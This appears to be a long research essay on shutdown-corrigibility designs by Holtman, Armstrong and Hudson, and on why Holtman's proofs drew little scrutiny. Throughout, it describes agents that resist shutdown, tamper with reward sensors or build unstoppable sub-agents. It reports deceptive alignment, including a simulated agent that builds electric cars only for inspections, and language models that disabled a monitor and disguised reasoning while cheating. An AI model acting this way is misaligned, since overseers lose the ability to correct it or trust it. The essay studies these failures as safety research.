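In Holtman's planning world, the oracle's screen stays blank. The oracle finds the answer that best predicts what would happen in that world, then displays it on the real screen. Nobody in the planning world reads the answer, so it can't be self-fulfilling there. If the oracle predicts an accident, people in the real world can use the prediction to prevent it, even though that makes the prediction false.

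Predicting what people would do with a blank screen is difficult when the real screen has always displayed an answer. An earlier design by Armstrong and O'Rourke occasionally hides a real answer, which provides examples to learn from. Holtman suggests that an oracle could also learn from occasions when people read an answer to an unrelated question, since this would give them as little information as a blank screen. The answers also become harder to interpret if people in the planning world respond to a blank screen by asking a second oracle.

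### What the world model now has to get right

Without a correction term, several earlier problems disappear. The agent doesn't have to average over cases that may have a probability of zero, as it did when Holtman used the 2015 correction in his factory example. It also gains nothing from sabotaging an imagined factory, because it no longer subtracts what that factory would earn. Designers can see the main safety property by following arrows in a diagram, whereas the 2020 paper needed a long proof.

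But the arrows show only the large-scale structure, which the designers draw themselves. The agent learns what happens inside the circles, and mistakes there can restore the incentive that the designers removed. If the agent's model wrongly predicted that pressing the stop button would blow up the factory, the agent would try to keep people away from the button.

The model might also include the agent's own computer, perhaps because the agent had read its design documents online. In that simulation, pressing the button might cut off the agent's robots. The designers would have removed the button's effect from their diagram, but the effect would still be in the model, so the agent would again have a reason to prevent the button from being pressed.

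Checking the model against past observations isn't enough to rule out such mistakes. A table of all past observations would pass perfectly, but it couldn't predict the result of an action the agent had never tried. Holtman requires the model to make good predictions for every combination of state and action. He expects a preference for simple models and some random experimentation to help achieve this, but nobody can test every combination in a complicated world.

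In an example from Holtman's 2020 paper, an agent paints pink polka dots on a robot. The agent has never seen a robot like this enter the building that houses its computer, and it wrongly predicts that the robot will almost certainly not set off the alarm that triggers a penalty. It sends the robot in to inject false production figures, which damages the software and eventually causes the factory to explode. Holtman considers this particular series of mistakes unlikely, but he thinks the risk of an agent misjudging a change to ordinary factory equipment would be harder to estimate.

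### Keeping the agent's hands off its computer

The requirement that the agent leave its reward function alone also comes up in a different form. Suppose a sensor counts paperclips and sends the number to the agent's computer. The agent can raise this number by making more paperclips or by altering the sensor or the computer. A planning world in which the stop button has no effect doesn't remove the incentive to alter them.

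Holtman's remedy starts with a cap on the reward for each step, for example 5,000 points. With a discount of 10% per step, the agent can then never gain more than 50,000 points by tampering. He also surrounds the sensor and the computer with alarms and sets the penalty for triggering one at 200 times the maximum gain, or 10 million points. Even if the agent has a 99% chance of avoiding detection, its expected penalty is 100,000 points, twice the most it could gain by tampering.

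The cap also affects the power limit. If no plan can score more than 50,000 points, a power limit set above that will never stop the agent.

Holtman proposes a decoy button, in its own alarmed zone, in case the agent finds a way to fool the alarms. Pressing it gives a reward larger than anything tampering could earn, say 60,000 points. Triggering that zone's alarm loses the agent 70,000 points, so an agent that can't fool the alarm leaves the button alone. An agent that can fool it, and has limited resources, should go for the decoy before attacking the computer. When the agent presses the button in the real world, an interlock shuts it down. The agent has no reason to disable the interlock, because the interlock has no effect in the planning world.

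If people can read and edit the planning world directly, they can add safeguards there that don't exist in reality, such as a strong barrier around the computer. They could also give the people in the planning world powerful weapons to make the agent less willing to start a fight. Holtman warns that these weapons could make an agent with an input terminal more dangerous. The people in its planning world may already want to attack because their terminal doesn't work, and better weapons would give the agent more reason to prevent that situation.

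Holtman argues that only the imagined agent in the planning world maximises the reward, while the real agent copies its actions. If the machine really works this way, this is a good answer to the objection that a sufficiently intelligent agent would notice that its interlocks stand in the way of its reward and remove them. But the design gives the real agent no reason to preserve this arrangement, so the computer needs alarms.

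### Machines built for a world without shutdown

Counterfactual planning doesn't solve the problem of sub-agents. In the planning world, pressing the button never stops the agent, so the agent has no need for sub-agents that stop when it does. The neglect of shutdown that Soares and colleagues found in 2015 therefore remains, and Holtman says the general problem of stopping every possible sub-agent is still unsolved.

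The power limit sometimes helps, because the agent's expected reward includes what its sub-agents will achieve. The interlock may therefore stop the agent before it finishes building a very powerful sub-agent. But if the expected reward exceeds the limit only once the sub-agent is running, the interlock stops only the main agent.

Designers could also add the 2020 penalties for losing flexibility. Holtman expected these to favour sub-agents that the agent can stop or redirect, but he noted that in some competitive situations, building a sub-agent that nobody can stop may be a winning move. The penalties would then have to outweigh what the agent could gain by winning.

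## Can these designs be applied to trained models?

Armstrong's and Holtman's designs start with a reward function that somebody has written down and an agent that plans by comparing predicted futures. Developers instead train today's large language models by gradient descent, which adjusts the numbers in a neural network a little at a time, in whatever direction improves its score on the training tasks. The resulting model can behave well in training, but nobody has written down its goal, and nobody can reliably work it out from the numbers.

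### The 2019 exchange

A commenter who had co-written *Risks from Learned Optimization* raised this objection in the discussion under Holtman's 2019 announcement. That paper, published in 2019 by Evan Hubinger, Chris van Merwijk and colleagues, is about trained models that pursue their own goals, which may differ from the goal their developers rewarded.

The commenter first took Holtman's agent for a "lonely engineer", a term they credited to MIRI. A lonely engineer has what Holtman calls a Platonic reward function, one that nothing in the world can change. The commenter argued that developers could not deliberately produce such an agent with gradient descent, which does not distinguish this kind of preference from an ordinary one. After Holtman explained that his main design uses a correction term instead, the commenter still thought the hardest part would be getting a trained model to always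 behave as the correction requires.

Suppose developers train two networks to run the car factory, and both switch to electric cars whenever someone presses the button. The first pursues the corrected reward. The second has only the goal of making petrol cars, and switches because it predicts that the developers will retrain it if it doesn't. Both get the same score, so gradient descent does not favor either. The second network will stop switching once it can do so without being retrained. Researchers call this deceptive alignment, and Holtman agreed that it was a real risk, at least for future systems.

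He also agreed that a correction in the training reward might not survive training intact, though he thought including it would probably help. He preferred to add the correction after the agent was trained. His correction works with any normal goal, however complex and opaque, and he argued from general theories of computation that a suitable software transformation must exist, but he didn't know how to apply it to a neural network. He thought this might be easier with a model that visibly searches through options and gives each a numerical score, so developers might do better to aim for such models than to avoid them.

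The commenter saw three ways for this plan to fail:

- The model might be too opaque for anyone to work out where to attach the correction.
- It might do something dangerous during training, before it has the correction.
- It might find a way to disable the correction.

Holtman addressed the danger during training only for a process that runs many candidate agents in a virtual environment and keeps the one with the highest score. Training in the real world would need further safeguards.

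He answered the worry that an agent might disable the correction by arguing that the correction itself gives the agent a reason to preserve it. His proofs support this only in part, since they assume that the agent's best action leaves its reward function alone (constraint C1), and his own agent gave up its correction in exchange for six petrol cars. The argument also assumes that the developers have attached the correction to the goal the model really pursues. If they attached it to some other number inside the network, the model's real goal gives it no reason to keep the correction.

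The opacity objection therefore still applies, because calculating Holtman's correction requires knowing how much the model expects to achieve under its present goal and under the new one. The commenter concluded that developers who can train a model to be transparent might as well train it to be corrigible too. A corrigible model could also help them make it more transparent.

Holtman's work does answer a different worry, that a learning agent's predictions will often be wrong. His 2020 agent learns how its world works and is indifferent to updates from the start. Suppose the factory agent wrongly expects 260 points from continued petrol production instead of 173. The correction at a button press uses the same wrong figure, so the agent expects 260 points whether or not the button is pressed. But its predictions have to agree with one another. If the part of the agent that makes plans expects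 173 points and the part that calculates the correction expects 180, the agent gains 7 points from a press. Designers can build in consistent predictions when they also write the goal, but the commenter's main objection was that they don't get to write it.

### Paying the agent as if it had refused

Rubi Hudson's corrigibility transformation makes the compensation part of the training reward, so developers don't have to add anything to a finished model. The design in *Corrigibility Transformation* first lets the agent refuse updates without penalty, which earlier designs did not allow. With each action, the agent also chooses whether to accept any update that arrives during that action. In *Defining corrigible and useful goals*, Hudson describes this as replacing a "Shutdown" button with a "Please Shut Down" button.

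The agent's reward for an action a is then

R_C = Q(a, refuse) + δ if it accepts updates, and Q(a, refuse) if it doesn't.

Q(a, refuse) is the total the agent predicts it would earn under its original goal if it took action a, refused any update and went on pursuing that goal. The bonus δ can be any positive number. The agent receives R_C after choosing the action but before carrying it out, and it cares only about this immediate reward. (Hudson calls such an agent myopic.)

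Suppose an agent earns 10 points for reaching a target. On the direct route, it crosses a tile that triggers a shutdown request half the time. It can first detour to a button that disables the tile, but detouring loses it 1 point. Let δ be 0.5.

| What the agent does | Expected score under the original goal | Reward after the transformation |
|---|---|---|
| Goes straight, refuses shutdown | 10 | 10 |
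| Goes straight, accepts shutdown | 5 | 10.5 |
| Presses the button first, refuses shutdown | 9 | 9 |
| Presses the button first, accepts shutdown | 9 | 9.5 |

Under the original goal, the agent goes straight to the target and refuses to shut down. If its designers removed the ability to refuse, it would make the detour, because 9 is more than 5. With the transformed reward, it goes straight and accepts shutdown. It gets the bonus whether or not a shutdown request arrives, so it has no reason to provoke one.

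Like Armstrong's correction, this gives the agent what it could have expected without the update. But it subtracts no penalty, because a myopic agent doesn't care what it will receive under its next goal. The agent also doesn't manage the news, because Q is the value of a choice the agent could actually make, not an average over the cases in which no request arrives.

The 2019 commenter had also favoured myopic agents. Holtman worried that an agent unable to consider long-term effects would be unsafe in many situations. Hudson's agent does consider those effects, because the prediction in its immediate reward covers the whole future.

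### What Hudson proved

Hudson calls a goal corrigible if the agent's best actions are the same as they would be if the goal were guaranteed to survive every update from a designated channel. The agent may still resist updates from any other source, such as a hacker.

The main theorem states that the transformed goal is corrigible and that, until the first update request, the agent scores as well on the original goal as an agent that pursues it directly. The proof is short. The reward for each action is already calculated on the assumption that the agent refuses updates, so a guarantee that its goal will survive them changes nothing. The bonus is the same for every action, so the agent ranks actions as it would under the original goal. Further results show that no other corrigible goal leads to a higher score on the original goal, that the agent lets people interrupt an action halfway through,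 and that it gains nothing by altering its own goal, because it has already received its reward by the time it acts.

This definition of corrigibility leaves the same gaps as Holtman's proofs. The transformed agent would still disable the stop button to gain a tenth of a car, as Holtman's does. Hudson acknowledges the problem in a footnote and advises making sure the agent would lose at least a little utility by disrupting the channels for updates.

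Ignoring an update must also have no bad consequences for the agent. In Holtman's example of a car factory facing an angry public, Q includes the attack that follows an ignored update, so the transformed agent would give up some cars to delay the update. Its goal still counts as corrigible, because the agent is trying to avoid the attack rather than the loss of its goal.

In the plain-language summary of *Corrigibility Transformation* for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Hudson writes that until now there was no reliable way to specify a goal that allows updates without hurting performance. This is too strong as a statement about theory, because Holtman had already proved that his agents follow their current goal exactly until an update arrives. In the car factory, his agent and Hudson's would make the same choices. Nayebi had also published a provably corrigible agent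 in 2025, though it can lose performance because it ranks obedience above its task.

Hudson's method improves on Holtman's by fitting the way developers train neural networks. Hudson's agent needs only a prediction of its total reward, which a network can learn from experience, whereas Holtman's needs a model of the world in which it can simulate a future under each goal.

### Agents that build other agents

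The transformation by itself doesn't make the agent build machines that obey shutdown. Like Holtman's agent without the penalty g_c, the transformed agent prefers to build a machine without a stop function if doing so takes fewer resources.

Hudson's extension deals separately with two reasons an agent might build an incorrigible agent. The first is that people might shut down a corrigible agent before it finishes its work. Hudson therefore gives the original agent the power to refuse updates on behalf of every agent it builds, and every agent those build in turn, and its reward is again calculated as if it uses this power. The second reason is that a corrigible agent may take more resources to build. To address this, Hudson subtracts a penalty for building an incorrigible agent. The penalty is larger than anything the agent could gain by choosing one action over another, so it never builds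 one.

The proof assumes that the designers know exactly which actions create incorrigible agents. Hudson doesn't define these actions in general, but suggests that for now designers could count any action that trains a neural network on an incorrigible goal. This rule would miss a crane with simple software and no off switch, and the agent could save resources by building things the rule misses. Hudson also measures performance against a goal that already includes the penalty, and concedes in *Defining corrigible and useful goals* that adding the penalty may slightly reduce performance on the original goal.

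### The experiments

Hudson trained small neural networks in a grid like the one in the example, but with two shutdown tiles on the way to the target. Each tile triggered a shutdown request 90% of the time unless the agent had disabled it with a button. Only one tile was a designated channel, so the agent was supposed to disable only the other. With both tiles active at the start, the transformed agent accepted shutdown from the designated tile in 89% of 64 training runs, close to the 90% request rate. None of the four alternatives, which included small and large rewards for shutting down, did so in more than 10% of runs. The agent that couldn't refuse shutdown had learned to disable the designated tile in 62.5% of runs.

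In another grid, an agent earned points for picking fruit, ripe or unripe. Picking an unripe fruit under supervision usually triggered an update that would make the agent pick only ripe ones. An ordinary agent picked the supervised fruit and refused nearly every update. An agent that couldn't refuse updates learned to avoid supervised fruit, much as a trained model might avoid showing a fault during testing. Where fruit was scarce, the transformed agent accepted updates 95% of the time, compared with 74% for an agent that got a large reward for accepting them. Where fruit was plentiful, the rates were similar, at 98% and 96%.

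Hudson also tested three language models, Kimi-K2.5, GPT-OSS-120B and GLM-5-Turbo, on 64 programming tasks that they could pass only by cheating. The prompt told them to cheat and warned that a monitor would read their reasoning and block their code if it noticed the cheating. When they could switch the monitor off, they did so in 73% of cases on average. With a prompt based on the transformation, this fell to 1%, and the share of cheating attempts in which a model tried to disguise its reasoning fell from 17% to 0.1%.

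This is weak evidence for the transformation, because nobody trained the models on it. The new prompt told them to act as though they would disable the monitor, "but without actually disabling the monitor", so the fall from 73% to 1% mainly shows that they followed an instruction, as o3 and GPT-5 did when researchers told them to allow shutdown. The drop in disguised reasoning is more interesting, because a model that acts as though the monitor will be off has no reason to hide anything. But the new prompt also left out the goal of not getting caught, which could explain the drop just as well.

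### Training a real model this way

Developers now try to get models to accept shutdown partly through written rules of conduct. Microsoft's draft code of September 2026 requires its models to accept shutdown, THE Journal reported that month, although the company had not yet used the draft in training. A rule like this has no correction term and comes with no proof. The commenter's objection also applies, because training may not make the model adopt the rule as its own.

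A reader of *Defining corrigible and useful goals* doubted that Hudson's method fits current training any better. Q requires estimates of the value of each possible action, but developers usually train language models by making successful actions more likely, without estimating those values. Hudson replied that a second output of the same network could make the estimates, and that for language models it would be enough to estimate how well things are going before and after each action. Because both outputs draw on the same information, Hudson thinks it reasonable to treat the estimates as the model's own beliefs.

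The reader also objected that models don't necessarily pursue the reward used to train them. Hudson agreed, but argued that a model without a goal has less reason to resist updates, and that the transformed reward favours accepting updates at every action. This is a better answer to the 2019 objection than Holtman's, because the training can help even if the model never adopts the intended goal. But it is a prediction about training that the theorems don't cover. The theorems also assume that the agent judges each action by what the action causes. Hudson expects training to produce agents that reason this way but knows of no method that guarantees it.

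The model's estimates can be accurate only if it experiences what happens when it refuses an update, so developers would have to let it refuse some updates during training. Hudson suggests making refusals rarer as training goes on and deciding at random whether each refusal succeeds, so that an important update gets through if people send it repeatedly. The reader thought that so much practice at resisting would be feasible only in a simulation. Hudson answered that a model that already understands the world well would need less practice, and that training any highly capable AI outside a simulation raises the same difficulty.

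## Why were Holtman's claims so little examined?

In 2019 Holtman announced a safety layer that would make "arbitrarily advanced utility maximizing agents" corrigible. Hudson later wrote in the abstract of *Corrigibility Transformation* that no earlier work specified a goal that allows corrections and still performs as well as the alternatives. Nayebi presents a framework as the "first complete formal solution to corrigibility in the off-switch game", a simple model in which a machine decides whether to let a person switch it off. Later authors could have started from Holtman's results if someone had confirmed or refuted them in detail, but most of the people who judged his paper in public had read only part of it.

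### Who had read what

Holtman announced the paper on the forum LessWrong in August 2019. In the comments, he had a long exchange with the commenter who wrote about trained models, and two other people made brief remarks. One hadn't read the paper and only pointed out that one of its abbreviations was already in use. Nobody discussed a proof. Holtman later recalled that around 2019 he had also tried to get MIRI to reconsider how hard corrigibility was, but MIRI showed no interest and he stopped trying.

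In 2021, Holtman published a forum post about the different meanings of "corrigibility". He wrote that newer designs provably met more of the 2015 desiderata, and linked to his paper as an example. Yudkowsky, a co-author of the 2015 paper, replied that he had never seen Holtman's and would be "very surprised" if it fulfilled the claims in its abstract. A researcher who studies power-seeking in AI agreed, writing that a safety layer for any utility maximiser would be "an absolute breakthrough" if Holtman really had one. This researcher had spent half an hour reading about six pages and writing the comment. Holtman remarked that two people had now objected to his abstract before reading the paper.

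In November 2022, Holtman commented under the announcement of the AI Alignment Awards, a contest with $100,000 in prizes for work on corrigibility and a related problem. He said the technical problem of corrigibility was mostly solved and listed papers that he thought supported this. One reader doubted that these solutions would work for an AI that could do things no human can, and planned to read one of Holtman's papers. Another started reading the 2019 paper and posted first impressions.

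By 2023, people on the forum were calling the paper "Holtman's neglected result". One asked for a technical summary, and another wrote one. In 2024, a reader recommended the paper to a researcher who had just proposed their own shutdown design, and the two disagreed about whether it worked.

| Year | Reader | What they had read | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Commenter on trained models | Enough to discuss the main design | The hardest part is training a model to behave this way |
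| 2021 | Yudkowsky | The abstract | Very large claims, not to be taken at face value |
| 2021 | Power-seeking researcher | The abstract and about 6 of 35 pages | Sceptical of the claims; no verdict on the rest |
| 2022 | Contest reader | Less than half | Solves a toy problem; a big deal if correct |
| 2023 | Author of the summary | The construction, in an hour or two; later sections in a skim | Doesn't solve corrigibility |
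| 2024 | Critic | About an hour's worth | "Basically doesn't work" |
| 2024 | Defender | Apparently the whole paper | Solves the 2015 version of the problem |

The defender came closest to checking the work. They found the proof intuitive and were rewriting the factory simulator in another programming language, as Holtman had hoped someone would. None of these readers mentioned the small gap in the written proof, which a line-by-line check would probably have revealed.

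Forum comments are an incomplete record of who examined the claims. Reviewers for the AGI-20 conference presumably read the short version of the 2020 paper, and a reader who checked a proof and found nothing wrong had little reason to say so.

### The 2024 objection

The critic's most specific complaint was that Holtman's agent would build successors that resist shutdown. Before the button press, the agent acts as if it will pursue its normal goal forever, so it has no reason to make its successors stoppable. The critic suspected a mistake in Holtman's proof that an incentive to protect the shutdown goal emerges, perhaps a forgotten term that cancels everything that happens after the press. The proof has no such mistake, but it covers only the goal in the agent's own memory, not separate machines.

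The defender replied that an agent with only the correction is indifferent between stoppable and unstoppable sub-agents, and that adding the penalty g_c makes it build the stoppable kind. The defender offered to program any counterexample the critic could describe. The critic then proposed one in which the agent makes only one choice, at the start. It can build a machine that makes one petrol car per step forever, or one that does so until someone presses the button and then switches to electric cars. The critic predicted that the agent with only the correction would prefer the first machine, and suspected that adding g_c wouldn't change this.

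In the factory example, suppose people press the button with 19 steps to go. The correction values the press at what the agent could still earn under the normal goal, given the state of the world at that moment. That is about 17.3 points if the machine ignores the button and goes on making petrol cars, but about 8.6 if it obeys, because it has already switched to electric cars. The agent therefore prefers the machine that ignores the button, as the critic predicted.

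The defender's answer is right for Holtman's own simulation, in which the second assembly line stops only when the main agent signals it. The main agent calculates the correction by considering a hypothetical future in which an agent has the normal goal. That agent would never send the stop signal, so the stoppable line scores the same as the other. The critic's machine responds to the button directly, so it switches in the hypothetical future too.

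With g_c, the agent builds the obedient machine instead. If it built the machine that ignores the button, it would incur the penalty of 10,000 at every step, because that machine would lose points for as long as it ran under the shutdown goal. The obedient machine avoids the penalty for at least part of the run, and even one penalty outweighs the extra petrol cars. At least in this example, the critic was right about the correction alone but not about the full design.

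The critic also considered Holtman's formalism "substantially worse" than that of the 2015 paper. Holtman's proofs have to work through recursive definitions because the formalism has many time steps, and the critic saw no new mechanism that justified this. Holtman also assumes that the agent can observe the whole state of the world at every step. The critic thought the formalism mostly made problems easier to miss.

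The 2015 model allows only one action before the button press, so it can't represent an agent repeatedly lobbying for an earlier or later press. It also can't represent an agent losing its reward function, because that function lies outside the modelled world. Full observation is an unrealistic assumption, but the basic idea doesn't need it, since Armstrong and O'Rourke calculate their corrective reward from a history of observations.

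The complaint about presentation is fairer. The critic spent "tens of minutes" looking up definitions before learning that Holtman's agent pursues only the normal goal before the button press and only the shutdown goal afterwards. The critic also disliked that the paper adds a patch for each new failure, and the defender agreed that the patches based on large fixed penalties weren't satisfying.

### Dense mathematics

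In 2023, Holtman said the 2019 paper had been neglected because it is "full of a lot of dense math", and that he couldn't fully blame people for ignoring it. Other readers' comments support this. One person who asked for a summary mentioned the paper's length. In 2021, a reader who liked the paper asked why it avoided the usual notation for conditional probability. Holtman answered that his own notation suited the style of his proofs. He had also suspected that the usual notation was holding back work on correction terms.

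That suspicion relates to the main difference between his correction and the 2015 one. In 2019, he had blamed the 2015 failure partly on the reward function being outside the world. By the time of the contest discussion, he no longer fully supported this and thought that Soares and colleagues had used a conditional probability where they needed a counterfactual. In the computer scientist Judea Pearl's sense, a counterfactual describes what would happen if someone intervened to change the world. In the coin example, conditioning on nobody having pressed the button selects the cases in which the coin landed heads, while calculating what the agent would earn from the present state if nobody had pressed it avoids that selection.

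Someone who missed this difference could easily conclude that Holtman had found nothing new. The 2023 summary describes his correction as simply the 2015 solution, which is the clearest sign that the presentation misled a reader.

But density can't be the whole explanation. The contest reader praised Holtman's writing as "admirably concrete and clear", although broken subscripts made some equations hard to read. Holtman also published two follow-up papers with more accessible mathematics, and in 2023 he was more upset about the neglect of those. He had been sending people to them for some time, recommending that newcomers start with *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* and perhaps never read the 2019 paper. This was sensible advice for understanding the idea, but it directed readers away from his most detailed proofs about agents that can change their own reward function.

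Holtman wasn't always keen to promote his work, either. When someone preparing a literature review asked him which paper to read, he said that Dutch custom prevented him from recommending his own recent one, and suggested a paper on reward tampering by other researchers.

### A word that changed its meaning

MIRI was already discussing the idea when Robert Miles suggested the name "corrigible" in May 2014, defining it as capable of being corrected, rectified or reformed. The 2015 paper associated the name with a shutdown button and a list of desiderata. When Holtman wrote his own paper, he assumed readers would think of that list.

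By late 2019, Holtman had discovered that people who wrote about corrigibility often didn't mean the kind defined in the 2015 paper. Some, like the researcher Paul Christiano, meant the corrigibility of an agent that learns what people prefer. In the discussion under his announcement, Holtman wrote that he often came across texts that cited the 2015 paper to introduce the word and then discussed this other kind. He gave *Risks from Learned Optimization* as an example, since its corrigible agent has to spend time learning about the goal its developers intended. An agent with Holtman's correction has no motivation to learn about that goal.

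In a thread called *Question: MIRI Corrigibility Agenda*, Holtman described MIRI's research on corrigibility as very different from Christiano's. Yudkowsky had speculated that a full solution might require the agent to have something like humility, or philosophical uncertainty. Holtman admitted that he wouldn't know how to begin formalising that, so he had worked on indifference instead.

Since then, the term "corrigibility" has come to have even less to do with shutdown buttons. In June 2024, Max Harms of MIRI began a series of posts on making corrigibility an agent's only goal. The first post links to Holtman's announcement. Harms describes a corrigible agent as one that regards itself as a flawed tool and tries to give the person it works for the power to fix its flaws.

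In an example from a discussion of the series, Alice is sad and sends her agent to buy groceries. She often eats ice cream to cheer herself up, and the agent, which has money left over, thinks she would want it to buy ice cream. One participant guessed that a fully aligned agent would buy it and a corrigible agent wouldn't, and Harms agreed. Holtman's theorems don't help with this case, because nobody has pressed a button.

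This drift affected how people judged Holtman's paper. The researcher who studied power-seeking said they were responding to it as if it were about the intuitive notion of corrigibility. They thought Holtman should distinguish the intuitive notion from the formal one, and mentioned that they wrote "POWER" for the quantity defined in their own proofs and "power" for the everyday idea. Holtman thought this departed too far from normal mathematical writing. The sceptical contest reader likewise doubted that anyone had solved corrigibility "as I see it".

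Holtman may have made his later work harder to find when he gave up defending the original meaning of "corrigibility" and tried to avoid the word in his technical papers. Neither of the follow-up titles contains it. In *Question: MIRI Corrigibility Agenda*, he describes a 2019 literature search that produced a list of some 60 papers, partly from Google Scholar's record of works citing the 2015 paper and partly from other search terms. He also complained in that thread that no reading list on corrigibility was up to date. Someone searching for the word could plausibly have missed his papers, but there is no direct evidence that anyone did.

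The critics of 2023 and 2024 both tested Holtman's agent against the 2015 requirements and thought it failed, so the change of meaning doesn't explain their verdicts.

### An abstract that promised a lot

The researcher who studies power-seeking said that the abstract made them hesitate to read the rest. In it, Holtman describes a safety layer for arbitrarily advanced agents, "including possible future agents with Artificial General Intelligence", and says that the layer provably works as intended in many worlds that aren't hostile. The researcher took this to be a claim about how real machines would behave in use. They asked whether Holtman could take AIXI, a theoretical agent that learns about its world and maximises reward, and guarantee that it would never prevent people from switching it off.

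Holtman answered that neither he nor anyone else could offer a guarantee with no remaining risk. AIXI can make prediction errors that the agent in his proofs cannot, and those errors could weaken the safety layer. He thought his critics had "utopian" expectations of mathematics and were disappointed in advance by a normal paper, whose theorems hold under stated conditions. When the researcher suggested that the paper showed only that an agent has a formal property, which might correspond to corrigible behaviour in certain situations, Holtman called this broadly correct.

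The researcher also asked how an agent could distinguish a person pressing the button from a rock falling on it. Holtman's agent is meant to stop after any press, whatever caused it, because he didn't trust a learned classifier to recognise people in every emergency, and a stop caused by a rock would only be an inconvenience. This is a good answer for a stop button, but it doesn't address the broader worry that a very capable learning system may have no clearly identifiable representation of "button pressed" in its model of the world.

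Holtman was entitled to state his conditions in the paper rather than the abstract, but in the same discussion he said he had proved that his agent meets all six desiderata under those conditions. His paper fully proves only desiderata 1 and 5. The sceptics were right to suspect that his claim was broader than his theorems, although they hadn't read far enough to show where.

### Experts who expected it to fail

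In late 2021, Yudkowsky wrote that people outside MIRI sometimes published papers claiming to have solved corrigibility. In his view, MIRI had already considered the ideas in these papers and rejected them because they wouldn't scale to powerful agents. Holtman replied that he was one of those people, although he had claimed only significant progress. He argued that Yudkowsky always assumed a powerful AI must satisfy certain coherence theorems, which describe how a rational agent has to plan. Every design for a corrigible agent violates such an assumption somewhere, so anyone who holds it can reject the design without examining the details.

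Yudkowsky then asked which coherence condition Holtman wanted to violate, and what shutdown behaviour would follow. Holtman answered that his agent plans with a deliberately wrong model of the world, which leaves out the shutdown mechanism of the agent's own computer. Yudkowsky worried that such an exception wouldn't survive as the agent became more intelligent. He compared it to training a simple AI to believe that 2 + 2 = 5. If the AI became much more intelligent, he expected it to start acting as if 2 + 2 = 4.

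Holtman considered his targeted error far less dangerous than a false belief about arithmetic. His proofs don't settle the disagreement, because they describe an agent whose way of planning never changes. Yudkowsky also mentioned an older objection to indifference, that an agent that treats a button press as impossible will tend to remove the useless button when it redesigns itself. Holtman acknowledged that his agent is indifferent to the fate of its button. Yudkowsky's general objection was therefore right about a real weakness in Holtman's paper, though Yudkowsky hadn't read the paper when he first commented on it.

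The 2015 paper may also have discouraged people from examining Holtman's claims because of what they thought it proved. The contest reader believed that MIRI had impossibility results for corrigibility and asked Holtman why they were false. He replied that MIRI had proved only that one approach fails. If many researchers believed this too, they would have had little reason to spend days on a claimed solution, but there is no way to tell how common the reader's belief was.

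### Attention to trained models

The first long discussion of Holtman's paper was mostly about whether his correction could persist in a trained model. The contest reader also thought that the hard part of alignment was how training produces a model, and that a good theoretical utility function was neither sufficient nor strictly necessary.

Holtman tried to join that conversation. Soon after his announcement, he adapted his factory simulator to show how a trained agent might deceive its developers. The agent earned 1 point for a petrol car and nothing for an electric one. An overseer who preferred electric cars inspected every fifth car and would reprogram the agent if that car ran on petrol. The agent repeatedly built four petrol cars, then an electric one for the inspection. At the last inspection, in step 25, it built a petrol car because the run was about to end and reprogramming no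 longer mattered.

The shift towards trained models explains why some readers considered the paper beside the point. It doesn't explain why people working on the theoretical problem, who were the natural audience for Holtman's work, didn't build on it. Enough people still cared about that problem in 2022 for a contest to offer prizes for work on it. Thornley's theorems began as part of an entry to that contest, and he built them on the 2015 paper. The 2024 critic was also working on a theoretical shutdown design.

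### An outsider and an insider

Holtman was self-funded and had no post at a research institute. Armstrong worked at the Future of Humanity Institute, which lists the 2015 paper by Soares and colleagues among its publications. In 2025, a commenter argued that Armstrong's indifference, with a known adjustment, had solved the narrow problem of switching between two goals. Thornley also discusses compensation as Armstrong's idea.

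This suggests that Armstrong received more of the credit, but not necessarily because of his institutional position. He had published the idea nine years before Holtman's paper and had helped write the paper that later researchers started from. His position also did not get his repairs accepted as a solution. In 2025, the online material for Yudkowsky and Soares's book still presented the problem as unsolved, eight years after Armstrong and O'Rourke had shown how to correct an agent for a change of goal. No reader in these discussions cited Holtman's lack of affiliation as a reason to ignore him, so its influence is conjecture.

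A position in the field might have given Holtman more time to defend his work. By 2023 he was busy with European AI policy and no longer followed the forum's theoretical discussions. His forum profile describes his work on AI standards, and in December 2023 he advertised a job at the AI Standards Lab.

There were also very few people who could have taken over. According to the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, which interviewed Harms for its podcast, he has worked at MIRI since 2017 and corrigibility is his main research agenda. Robert Wiblin wrote in his summary of the interview that Harms thinks effectively nobody works on corrigibility full-time. The 2024 critic estimated that simplifying Holtman's paper until its problems became obvious would take a day or two, and suggested that the defender do it.
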